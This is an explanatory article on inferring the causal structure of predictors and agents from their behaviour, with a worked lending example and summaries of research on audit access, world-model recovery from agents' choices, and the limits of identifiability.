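# Recovering the causal structure of machine-learning models from their behaviour, and its use in auditing for unfair dependence

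## What it means to recover a predictor's causal structure

A predictor is a trained model that turns inputs into an output such as a credit score, a diagnosis or a choice between job candidates. Its developers often cannot explain what its outputs depend on, because a large neural network consists of fitted numbers with no obvious individual meaning. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and the philosophy of science have therefore tried to infer the causes of a predictor's outputs from its behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives on known inputs. This matters to regulators because law and policy forbid certain decisions from depending on protected attributes such as race or sex.

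A predictor's "causal structure" can mean at least three things: the inputs that cause its output, the computation inside it, or what it has learned about cause and effect in its domain. A made-up example of a lender, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how much these can differ.

### A lender with two inputs

Half of the lender's applicants belong to group 0 and half to group 1; call the group A. Each applicant lives in one of two postcode districts, Z = 0 or Z = 1. In group 1, 80% live in district 1, and in group 0 only 20% do. Income I is either high (1) or low (0). In district 0, 70% of people have a high income, against 40% in district 1. The lender computes a score

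S = 0.2 + 0.5·I − 0.1·Z

and never sees A. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. This lender's graph has four arrows: A→Z, Z→I, Z→S and I→S.

The effect of postcode on the score depends on what is changed. If a tester submits the same application twice and changes only the postcode field, from 0 to 1, the score drops by 0.10. If people actually move from district 0 to district 1, their chance of a high income also falls from 0.7 to 0.4, which lowers the average score by a further 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The total drop is then 0.25, from 0.55 to 0.30. Both figures are correct, but the second includes the effect of district on income, which is a fact about the town and not part of the lender's formula.

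Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the distinction by giving each feature two copies, the person's true feature and the value that goes into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but a tester can enter a different value. The inputs cause the output regardless of the causal relations among the true features, so working out the 0.10, unlike the 0.25, requires no causal knowledge of the world outside the computer.

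Confusing the predictor's causal structure with the world's can harm applicants. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, whose lender approves a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. If only the salary changes, it has to rise to $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. An adviser who looked only at the predictor would therefore recommend a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

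### What causes the score, what computes it, and what it reflects

In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2025) count an input as a direct cause of a prediction if changing it alters the output for at least one fixed setting of the other inputs. By that test, postcode and income are direct causes of the score, but group is not. When the inputs are pixels or words, the causes worth naming are usually concepts, which are features such as wing shape or writing tone that depend on many raw inputs.

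Group still matters in another way. The average score is 0.50 in group 0 and 0.35 in group 1, a gap that later analysis can divide among the causal paths that produce it. Whether the score "depends on" group therefore varies with the definition, and a lender and a critic could give opposite answers and both be right. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define the competing senses separately in *Null importance*. Group is functionally irrelevant to the lender's score because A doesn't appear in the formula. It is also conditionally irrelevant, because learning an applicant's group adds nothing for someone who already knows their postcode and income. But group and score are statistically dependent across the population, and group is causally relevant too, since a change in A would shift postcode and, through it, everything downstream.

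This leaves open how the software computes its output. The lender's software might multiply and add, as the formula suggests, or it might equally look up each application in a table of four entries (0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6). The two programs give the same output for every possible applicant, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to change how the software treats postcode, because that would take two edits to the table but only one to the formula.

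What the predictor has learned about its domain is also a separate question. Researchers use the term "world model" for the information a predictor or agent has about how its domain works, including the effects of actions. The scoring formula has no term for the effect of postcode on income, and it would be the same in a town where income instead determined which district people could afford.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

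A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable to the causal graph. In the formal treatment by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, each equation gives a variable from its direct causes and from background noise, and a probability distribution over the noise completes the model. For the lender, A is a coin toss and the rest can be written with two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂:

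- Z = 1 if U₁ < 0.2 + 0.6·A, otherwise 0
- I = 1 if U₂ < 0.7 − 0.3·Z, otherwise 0
- S = 0.2 + 0.5·I − 0.1·Z

An intervention, written do(Z = 1), replaces the equation for Z with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Income still responds to the new postcode, so the model gives a drop of 0.25. The tester who edits only the postcode field intervenes on both postcode and income, because income is held at its old value, and gets a drop of 0.10.

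In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing implies about another, intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

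The lender can measure associations from its files, where high-income applicants score 0.53 more on average than low-income ones (0.66 against 0.13). But intervening to raise people's incomes would add only 0.50. The rest of the gap comes from postcode, because only 36% of high-income applicants live in district 1, against 67% of low-income ones. Postcode is a confounder here, a common cause of income and score that makes the two more strongly associated than income's own effect would.

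A discrepancy of 0.03 is harmless, but confounding can also reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a model in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did. The drug looks effective because doctors in this model prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease show.

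A counterfactual question asked of this model might be what score a low-income applicant from district 1, who scored 0.10, would have received had she lived in district 0. Her low income implies that U₂ was at least 0.4. In district 0 she would have had a high income if U₂ was below 0.7. Given that U₂ was at least 0.4, the probability of this is one half, so her expected score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. This number depends on the exact form of the income equation. Another equation with the same probabilities can give a different expected score, which illustrates why evidence at one level does not settle questions at the next.

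A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. An equivalence class is a set of structures that fit the evidence equally well. For example, in the lender's files, which have columns for postcode, income and score, living in District 1 is correlated with low income. Living there may lower income, low income may push people there, or an unrecorded factor may cause both. These explanations fit the files equally well, so they belong to one equivalence class. The effect of moving house is therefore not identifiable, because it is 0.25 if the district affects income as assumed above and 0.10 if it does not.

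Adding a column for group would help determine the direction of the arrow between postcode and income. High incomes are more common in group 0 (64%) than in group 1 (46%), but within each district they are equally common in both groups. If group and income were separate influences on postcode, they would be unrelated overall, but the data show that they are related. If we also assume that group comes first, that it shares no hidden cause with the other variables, and that no effects happen to cancel out, the only possible arrow between postcode and income runs from postcode to income. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, describes the general method, which uses tests for such independences to remove and orient arrows. He stresses that it often leaves some arrows undirected, and that it cannot direct the arrow at all when there are only two variables.

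### Logs, queries and internals

How much an investigator can learn also depends on their access to the predictor. With logged data, they have only past inputs and outputs. With query access, they can also run the predictor on inputs they choose. With internal access, they can also see the network's weights (the fitted numbers) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input).

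New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and these audits rely mainly on logs. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law's rules call for historical data and permit test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The same paper argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit. It compares query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every part. Policy writing often calls query access "black-box" and internal access "white-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places a "gray-box" level between them, with partial views such as the probabilities behind an output, and treats training data, source code and company documents as a separate kind of access.

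The lender's logs are enough to determine the whole input-output formula, because all four combinations of postcode and income occur among its applicants and the score has no randomness. If the postcode column were missing, the effect of income on the score would appear to be 0.53. If nobody in district 0 had a low income, the logs would hold no score for that combination, but a tester with query access could get one by entering it. Only internal access would show whether the software computes the score with the formula or looks it up in the four-entry table.

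An investigator sometimes needs other resources more than greater access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model they could see, how many queries they had, and the auditors' size. For estimating the difference in average prediction between two groups (0.15 for the lender), queries and size mattered more than access. Access mattered most for detecting a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input.

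### Why a predictor is open to experiment, and the world is not

Chen and Bhatia propose giving a predictor its own causal graph, in which the only arrows touching the prediction run into it from the inputs. They argue that changing a prediction cannot alter the inputs that produced it, and that only the inputs can influence the prediction. Their example is a model that predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. Changing the prescription need not affect the symptom in an ordinary causal graph of the clinic, but it can change the predicted symptom in the predictor's graph, because prescription is one of the inputs.

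Such a system is unusually convenient to study, partly because it can process the same application a thousand times. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that to test a firm's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to assemble everyone involved and have them judge invented applications, and they could easily misreport their preferences. The paper also says that the results from a program are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong because it assumes that the developer passes on the model's real answers.

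An auditor can even answer counterfactual questions about a deterministic predictor by changing an input and running it again. Pearl observes that nobody can rerun an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. But when the low-income applicant from district 1, who scored 0.10, has her form resubmitted with the other postcode, the model returns 0.20, exactly the score the lender would have computed had she entered that postcode. If a model samples its outputs at random, the auditor needs to use the same random draws or average over many runs. Buijsman hesitates to call this causation because software is an abstract object, though he accepts that outputs depend counterfactually on inputs and that the tools of causal inference apply. His objection does not apply to a particular program running on a physical machine, which is what an auditor queries.

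But had she really lived in district 0, she could have expected a score of 0.45, not 0.20. An auditor could not work out the 0.45 from unlimited queries or even the lender's full code, because it also depends on how districts affect incomes. Buijsman gives an example in which mistaking a model's dependences for facts about the world could kill patients. A model trained on hospital records assigned a lower risk of death from pneumonia to patients who also had asthma. The hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A perfect account of the model's dependences would include an arrow from asthma to lower risk, even though that arrow would be wrong as medical advice.

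A predictor's reliance on a feature can overstate or understate that feature's effect on the outcome. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built five small artificial worlds and compared how heavily a predictor relied on a feature with how much intervening on that feature would change the outcome. A feature that was an effect of the outcome ranked high for prediction, though manipulating it would not change the outcome. A remote cause with a large effect on the outcome ranked low for prediction when the inputs also included a later link in the causal chain.

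Searching a model's internals for parts that represent things in the world does not generally help either. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare two models that predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. The first is a straight line based on the grade in Portuguese, and its slope of 0.77 directly describes the strength of an association. The second is a three-layer neural network that uses all the available features. It reduces the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights do not correspond to anything in a school. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that the network as a whole can still support conclusions about pupils if the analysis suits that purpose. Without further assumptions, those conclusions are about associations, not causes.

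## Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

A network fitted to ordinary data supports conclusions only about associations, but a capable agent's choices can also provide evidence about causes. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to gain a measurable payoff, called its utility. If it keeps choosing well while someone changes how its environment works, its choices must take account of what causes what. An investigator who knows the payoffs can then infer those causes from its choices.

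Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that a model of the world can be recovered from an agent's choices under demanding conditions. The investigator must know the utility function and the list of relevant variables, including any common causes. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. There must also be no single decision that is best in every state of the environment, because the agent could then make that decision and ignore its environment.

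The most demanding condition is that the agent must choose almost as well as possible under every mixture of local interventions, including mixtures that hide some of its inputs. A local intervention resets a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or flipping it. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and the agent is told which mixture is in force. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best achievable.

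### The mixture at which the best decision switches

Suppose a rival lender in the town from the lender example has an agent that must approve or refuse the next application without seeing it. Lending to someone with a high income earns 1, lending to someone with a low income loses 1, and refusing earns 0. In district 1, 40% of people have a high income, and in district 0, 70% do. The investigator knows the payoffs but not these percentages, or whether district affects income at all.

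The investigator announces that the next applicant will be someone moved to district 1, with probability q, or otherwise someone with a guaranteed high income. Approving the first has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and approving the second has a payoff of 1. The expected payoff of approval is therefore −0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 1.2q, so a perfect agent approves when q is below 5/6 and refuses when q is above it.

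The investigator sees only where the decision switches, which is where approving and refusing are equally good. If x is the unknown payoff from lending in district 1, then (5/6)x + 1/6 = 0 at that point, so x = −0.2. Since x is the share of people with high incomes minus the share with low ones, 40% of people moved to district 1 must have a high income.

Approval is the better choice for people moved to district 0, so the investigator mixes in people with a guaranteed low income instead. The agent now switches at q = 5/7, which implies a payoff of 0.4 and a high-income share of 70%. The shares differ between districts, so district affects income. If income determined district, moving people would leave their incomes unchanged, and both searches would give the town-wide share of 55%.

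The procedure then works back from the payoff one variable at a time. Once the investigator knows the effect of district, they can set group to 1 and then to 0, and calculate from the two switch points that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in district 1. Changing group while holding district fixed does not move the switch point, which rules out a direct arrow from group to income. The investigator has now recovered the chain from group to district to income, along with its probabilities, from approvals and refusals. The lender's files on postcode, income and score were not enough to determine even the direction of the arrow between district and income.

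To find a switch point, Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws q at random many times and records how often the agent makes each choice. In the search for district 1, the agent would approve in about 83% of draws. With a perfect agent and enough draws, the method recovers the exact graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff, whether directly or through what the agent observes. The only exceptions are environments with finely tuned numbers, such as one where a variable changes the spread of a quantity but not its average, and the payoff depends only on the average.

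This is consistent with the rule that associations alone rarely settle questions about interventions, because the agent's choices are responses to interventions and so are stronger evidence than associations. Richens and Everitt were surprised that the responses of a single variable, the decision, are enough to recover the causal relations among all the others.

### Mistakes by the agent

Real agents do not always make the best choice. If the loan agent has a regret of up to 0.05, it may choose wrongly between approving and refusing when the other choice would be better by up to that amount. Its switch for district 1 could then appear between 0.79 and 0.875, and the investigator's estimate of the high-income share could fall between 37% and 43%. Richens and Everitt prove that, when regret is small, the error in every recovered probability grows at most in proportion to it. The recovered graph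 may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. They measured the errors in the recovered graphs and probabilities at different levels of regret and compared them with random guessing. Because the data were simulated, the experiment tests the algorithm and how regret affects it, but not whether any trained system chooses well enough for the method to apply.

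Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after any of these changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with known side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

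The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If a method could turn a dataset into such an agent, the agent's choices would determine the causal graph, so the data must have determined it too. The lender's files fit several graphs, so no method that uses them alone can be guaranteed to produce an agent that chooses well after every intervention.

### Changing the agent's goal instead of its environment

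*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment unchanged and varies the agent's goal. The agent moves through a finite set of states, always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The aim is to recover these transition probabilities from the actions the agent picks for different goals.

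A hypothetical warehouse robot lifts a box from a shelf with probability p = 0.7. The investigator tells it either to turn left now and then succeed in at most k of ten attempts, or to turn right now and then succeed in more than k. Nothing the robot does later can change the odds of an attempt, so its first move should depend only on which outcome is more likely. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so with k = 6 a capable robot turns right. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so with k = 7 it turns left. The switch occurs at the median number of successes, and dividing that by ten gives an estimate of p, here 0.7. The investigator only needs to see the robot's first move for each k, not any of its lifting attempts.

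The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Each attempt adds two (return to the shelf, then get the specified result) and the opening move adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. The agent is allowed a failure rate δ, which means that it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is then at most

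√(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

For p = 0.5 this gives:

| Goal depth n | Attempts | Largest error, δ = 0 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the right-hand column, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have learned p to within 0.10, provided that it maintains this rate at depth 501. The bound is also conservative, because for a perfect agent the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

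The bound is less helpful for rare events. If an event has probability p = 0.01, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent at depth 51 could be off by 0.02, twice the true probability, so the recovered model might omit the event. An investigator worried about rare accidents would need an agent competent at much longer goals, and few systems have to handle goals with thousands of ordered parts.

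Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals extend only to the outcome of its next action, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability, even if it chooses perfectly. Such an agent needs to know which action makes an outcome most likely, but not how likely the outcome is. If every action had the same chance of success, the same choices would be optimal whether that chance was 1% or 99%.

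The experiment used one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which an action taken in a given state had at most five possible results. Agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, and a simplified version of the algorithm then queried them. With 500 steps of training and goals of depth up to 10, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more, the average error was 0.031. Deeper goals helped little for the agents trained on 500 steps, where even a depth of 600 only reduced the error to 0.155.

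All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recovery still worked. These agents were built to plan with an explicit model, which they had learned from their training data, although the algorithm never saw it. The experiment did not test the theorem's more striking implication, which concerns agents that nobody designed to have a model.

A complete table of transition probabilities also contains less information than a causal graph. If two features of a state change at the same moment, the table is usually consistent with a causal arrow between them in either direction. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

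### Agents that randomise or cannot see where they are

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some trade-offs.

An agent that can randomise could answer every either-or goal by tossing a fair coin. It would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about p. For agents that can randomise, Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and the error bound is looser than for agents that can't. With p = 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

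The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. This is why it applies even to an agent that can't tell any of its states apart. A blindfolded robot could wander at random until it reached the shelf, completing the goal without knowing it. The robot needs knowledge only for its first move, because it must still judge which half of the goal is likelier. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if delay carried a penalty.

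Cifuentes's most practical improvement is to simplify the goals. With 25 attempts, the original either-or goal covers every order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal, such as one success or a run of failures. Suppose the probability of success, p, is 0.3. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34, so a perfect agent prefers them to one success. Four in a row have a probability of 0.24, so it prefers the success. These two choices place p between 0.28 and 0.32. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the general bound in the original theorem.

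### Why a scoring model has no switch points

An ordinary predictor does not supply the evidence these theorems require. The lender's scoring formula takes a postcode and an income, and has no input for whether people now move between districts at random. It returns the same score for the same application whatever mixture the investigator announces, so the investigator finds no switch. Query access does not help, because editing the postcode field reveals nothing about the town.

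Richens and Everitt count classification as a decision covered by their theorem. They also note that the theorem would apply to an agent that copes with unannounced changes, since it could ignore the announcements. But a fixed rule cannot cope with every change. With its inputs hidden, it would have to give the same answer in every environment, and by assumption no single answer is always best. A language model is a better candidate because a prompt can describe the change, though the model might still not choose nearly optimally.

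That is also hard to check, because regret is measured against the best achievable payoff, and working out that payoff after an intervention generally requires either a causal model of the environment or a great many trials. Someone who already has the model doesn't need to recover it. The method is therefore most useful when there is independent reason to trust the agent's competence, such as a long record of success under varied conditions.

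### The environment's model and the agent's own

Even successful recovery yields only a model of the environment. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) stresses that the theorem does not show how the agent represents this model internally, or whether it does so at all. A large enough lookup table could make practically the same choices as an agent that reasoned about districts and incomes.

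Richens and colleagues set out to recover the true dynamics of the environment, but do not claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. They also describe a variant in which the agent chooses nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, which may be false, and the same algorithm recovers those beliefs. This variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot be evidence that one exists. The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which a search of the agent's activations might find.

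Everything so far has relied on knowing the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives choices from a goal and a model of the world, while inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique, infers the goal from choices and a model. Their own method infers the model from choices and the goal. Levine notes that without further assumptions it is impossible in principle to recover both goal and model from behaviour, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

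An investigator who misjudges the loan agent's losses will also misjudge its beliefs. The agent's switch at 5/6 implied that 40% of people in district 1 have a high income, assuming that a bad loan loses 1. If a bad loan actually loses 2, the same switch implies a share of 60%, because 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 and 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 both equal −0.2.

To separate these two cases, the investigator could offer mixtures of guaranteed high and guaranteed low incomes in announced proportions, so that the agent needs no beliefs about the town. If a bad loan cost 1, the agent would start approving when the chance of a high income passed one half; if it cost 2, the threshold would be two thirds. This test works only if the agent believes the announcement and acts on its interests without systematic error. Without those assumptions, a strange choice could reflect an unusual goal, a false belief or a mistake.

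### Choices that go against beliefs

Language model agents sometimes fail to take the best action according to their own beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small language model, as it moved through a grid described in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and inferred how much it valued each situation from its choices. They then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action according to those beliefs. The loss averaged 0.467 when the model was forced to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

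In three documented failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway. Anyone inferring its beliefs from its choices would conclude that it thought the way was open.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's actions in unfamiliar states before reasoning and only 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The study also covers one small model in one grid, and stronger models may act on their beliefs more consistently. Still, reasoning narrowed the gap, which suggests that an investigator should let a model reason before recording its choice.

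Language models also tend to sample their answers at random, whereas Richens and Everitt's proof assumes unlimited queries that each return the agent's exact policy. In the realistic version, each query returns one action sampled from the policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many such queries an investigator needs to recover the graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on regret. Levine proposes starting with just two binary variables.

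If an agent never errs or varies its answers, ten queries are enough to locate a switch point to within 0.001, because each query can halve the remaining interval. If the agent answers erratically near the switch, any step could send the search into the wrong half. There can also be too many switch points to locate, because the proof covers each variable under every setting of the others. For 20 binary variables, that makes 20 × 2¹⁹ cases, or more than ten million.

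## Why behaviour alone leaves the structure undetermined

Some obstacles would remain even if an investigator could pay for ten million cases. Different causal graphs can produce the same data, different formulas can give every real applicant the same score, and a predictor can be accurate without using the mechanism behind its data. How much these problems matter depends on whether the investigator is asking about the predictor or about the world, and on what access they have.

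### Different graphs, same data

In the lender's town, district and income occur together in these proportions:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| District 0 | 15% | 35% |
| District 1 | 30% | 20% |

A model in which district affects income can generate this table by assigning each person a district with a fair coin toss, then giving them a high income with probability 0.7 in district 0 and 0.4 in district 1. A model in which income affects district can generate the same table by giving 55% of people a high income, then placing 4/11 of them and 2/3 of everyone else in district 1. Because both models produce the same table, collecting more records could not show which is right. But moving people between districts would change their incomes only if the first model is right. Any joint distribution of two variables can be generated in either direction, because P(X)·P(Y|X) always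 equals P(Y)·P(X|Y).

Adding a third variable only sometimes settles which way the arrows point. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among their variables, including those that hold only once some variable is known. The graphs A→Z→I, A←Z→I and A←Z←I are Markov equivalent because they all imply that group and income are unrelated among people in the same district, and imply no other independence. This is why the direction of the arrow between district and income could be inferred from the lender's files only by assuming that group comes first.

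Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three binary variables. In one model, X is a coin toss, Z copies X, and Y copies Z. In the other, Y is the coin toss, Z copies Y, and X copies Z. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the two models produce identical data. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

Their causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this to the three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that agrees with it on everything at one level and disagrees at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. Whenever variables are related, a rival model can attribute the whole relationship to a single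 hidden common cause, so that no observed variable affects any other.

A lack of association is just as inconclusive. In another of their examples, half of the patients take a treatment and half recover, with no relationship between the two. The treatment may do nothing, or treating everyone might raise recovery from 50% to 75%, if the quarter of patients it would cure are all among those who don't take it. A randomized trial would distinguish these two possibilities, but not others. If half of the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups, the treatment may affect nobody, or it may save half and kill the other half.

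*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) applies the theorem to neural networks that have the form of a structural causal model. It concludes that, for almost any true model, such a network can match the observed data perfectly and still give different answers from the true model about interventions. A larger network or dataset would not help, because the fit is already perfect. Merging many variables into a few high-level ones would not help either, because *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models with coarser variables.

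This obstacle limits what a predictor can have learned about the world, so even full access to the predictor does not remove it. An investigator who could read every weight might find that a network treats district as a cause of income, but the lender's records would not have supported that direction over the reverse. A language model is a partial exception, because its training text includes reports of experiments. Finding which inputs cause the prediction is much easier, because the causal arrows can run only from the inputs to the prediction. Confounding is then a problem only if the logs omit an input that the predictor uses.

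Causal assumptions from outside the data can settle what the data leave undetermined. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) uses the example of people who take more aspirin for worse headaches, so that severity confounds the relationship between the dose and how long the headache lasts. To work out the effect of assigning a dose, the paper assumes that severity is the only common cause of dose and duration, and that a given dose works equally well whether or not people chose it. The effect then follows from ordinary probability theory. For the lender, it would be enough to assume that district affects income and that the two share no hidden cause.

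### Inputs that always move together

Suppose the lender's files also record W, the branch where each person applied. Everyone in district 0 has used branch 0 and everyone in district 1 has used branch 1, so W equals Z in every record. These two formulas then give every applicant on file the same score:

- S = 0.2 + 0.5·I − 0.1·Z
- S = 0.2 + 0.5·I − 0.1·W

Any formula that divides the penalty of 0.1 between district and branch also fits the records, as does 0.2 + 0.5·I − 0.3·Z + 0.2·W. When there were only two inputs, the logs determined the lender's formula because every combination occurred. With three inputs there are eight combinations, and the records contain only four. Even if the software only approved or refused people, it could treat the other four combinations in 2⁴ = 16 ways without contradicting the records.

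This obstacle makes it harder to find which inputs cause the output, and it is severe for anyone who has only logs. An auditor with query access can tell the two formulas apart by entering a low-income application from district 1 at branch 0, for which the first formula returns 0.10 and the second returns 0.20.

The answer is informative about the function but may reveal little about real cases, because nobody with that combination has ever applied. If the predictor is a neural network, its output for a combination missing from its training data may also depend more on its random starting weights than on anything the lender intended. Under either formula, people in district 1 score 0.10 less than people in district 0 with the same income. An auditor who edited only the postcode field of the second formula would see no change in the score, and might wrongly conclude that applicants from the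 two districts fare equally well. The difference between the formulas would matter if branch 1 closed and everyone had to use branch 0, because under the second formula the score of everyone in district 1 would then rise by 0.10.

Inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but near-copies cause almost the same problem. If 1% of applicants used the other district's branch, the wrong formula would misjudge their scores by 0.10, but the average error across all applicants would be only 0.001. Many models can therefore be about equally accurate while depending on different inputs, which is called model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. Finding that one accurate model relies on postcode does not show that accurate prediction requires postcode, and retraining might produce a model that relies on branch instead.

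Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, produced this situation with images of three handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a selected digit is at least 5. The selected digit is the left of the last two if the first digit is below 5, and the right otherwise. In the training images large digits were reddish and small digits greenish, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Networks trained on up to 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of edits, as often as a pure colour rule would, because they had learned to use colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour, training on enough images reduced the disagreement to 3%.

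Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from such records. If two candidate models both fit the records but disagree on some share of edits, any method that uses only the records must be wrong about at least one of the models on at least half that share. More records of the same kind do not lower this limit.

Explanations of a network's internals are not unique either. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to telling a magnetized iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet can distinguish them.

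When only logs are available, the obstacle disappears if they contain every combination of inputs often enough. Assigning random colours to a tenth of the digits nearly met this condition.

### Certifying agreement instead of finding the true model

An auditor may not need to know which candidate model is true if all the remaining candidates agree on the changes of interest. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with every candidate that fits the records. Their procedure finds the smallest permitted edit to an observed case that makes two candidates disagree, submits the edited case to the real system, and discards every candidate that the output contradicts. It stops when no permitted edit within a size limit would separate any two remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate then agrees with it on all permitted edits within the limit.

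If the auditor assumes that the lender's penalty of 0.1 is divided between district and branch in some unknown proportion, one query is enough to find that proportion. If a low-income application from district 1 at branch 0 scores 0.17, then 0.03 of the penalty comes from district and 0.07 from branch. Without that assumption, the auditor would have to query all four missing combinations.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on 18 image networks, with ten images for each. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, which took about an eighth of the total effort of edits chosen completely at random. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of images, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate.

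If no candidate is correct, the certificate can be wrong without warning. Three of the networks had an extra component that bypassed a part every candidate relied on. When the permitted interventions included setting that part directly, 97% of runs at the higher cost limit ended with an invalid certificate, because the procedure tests only what the candidates disagree about and they all made the same mistake. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of these invalid certificates. The networks were also unusually easy to describe, because each had a single internal unit for each digit.

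### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of the planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses could not solve. Both approaches predict ordinary orbits well, so a predictor that is accurate on those orbits could be using either one. Queries about ordinary orbits therefore cannot determine how the predictor computes its answers or what it has learned about the world.

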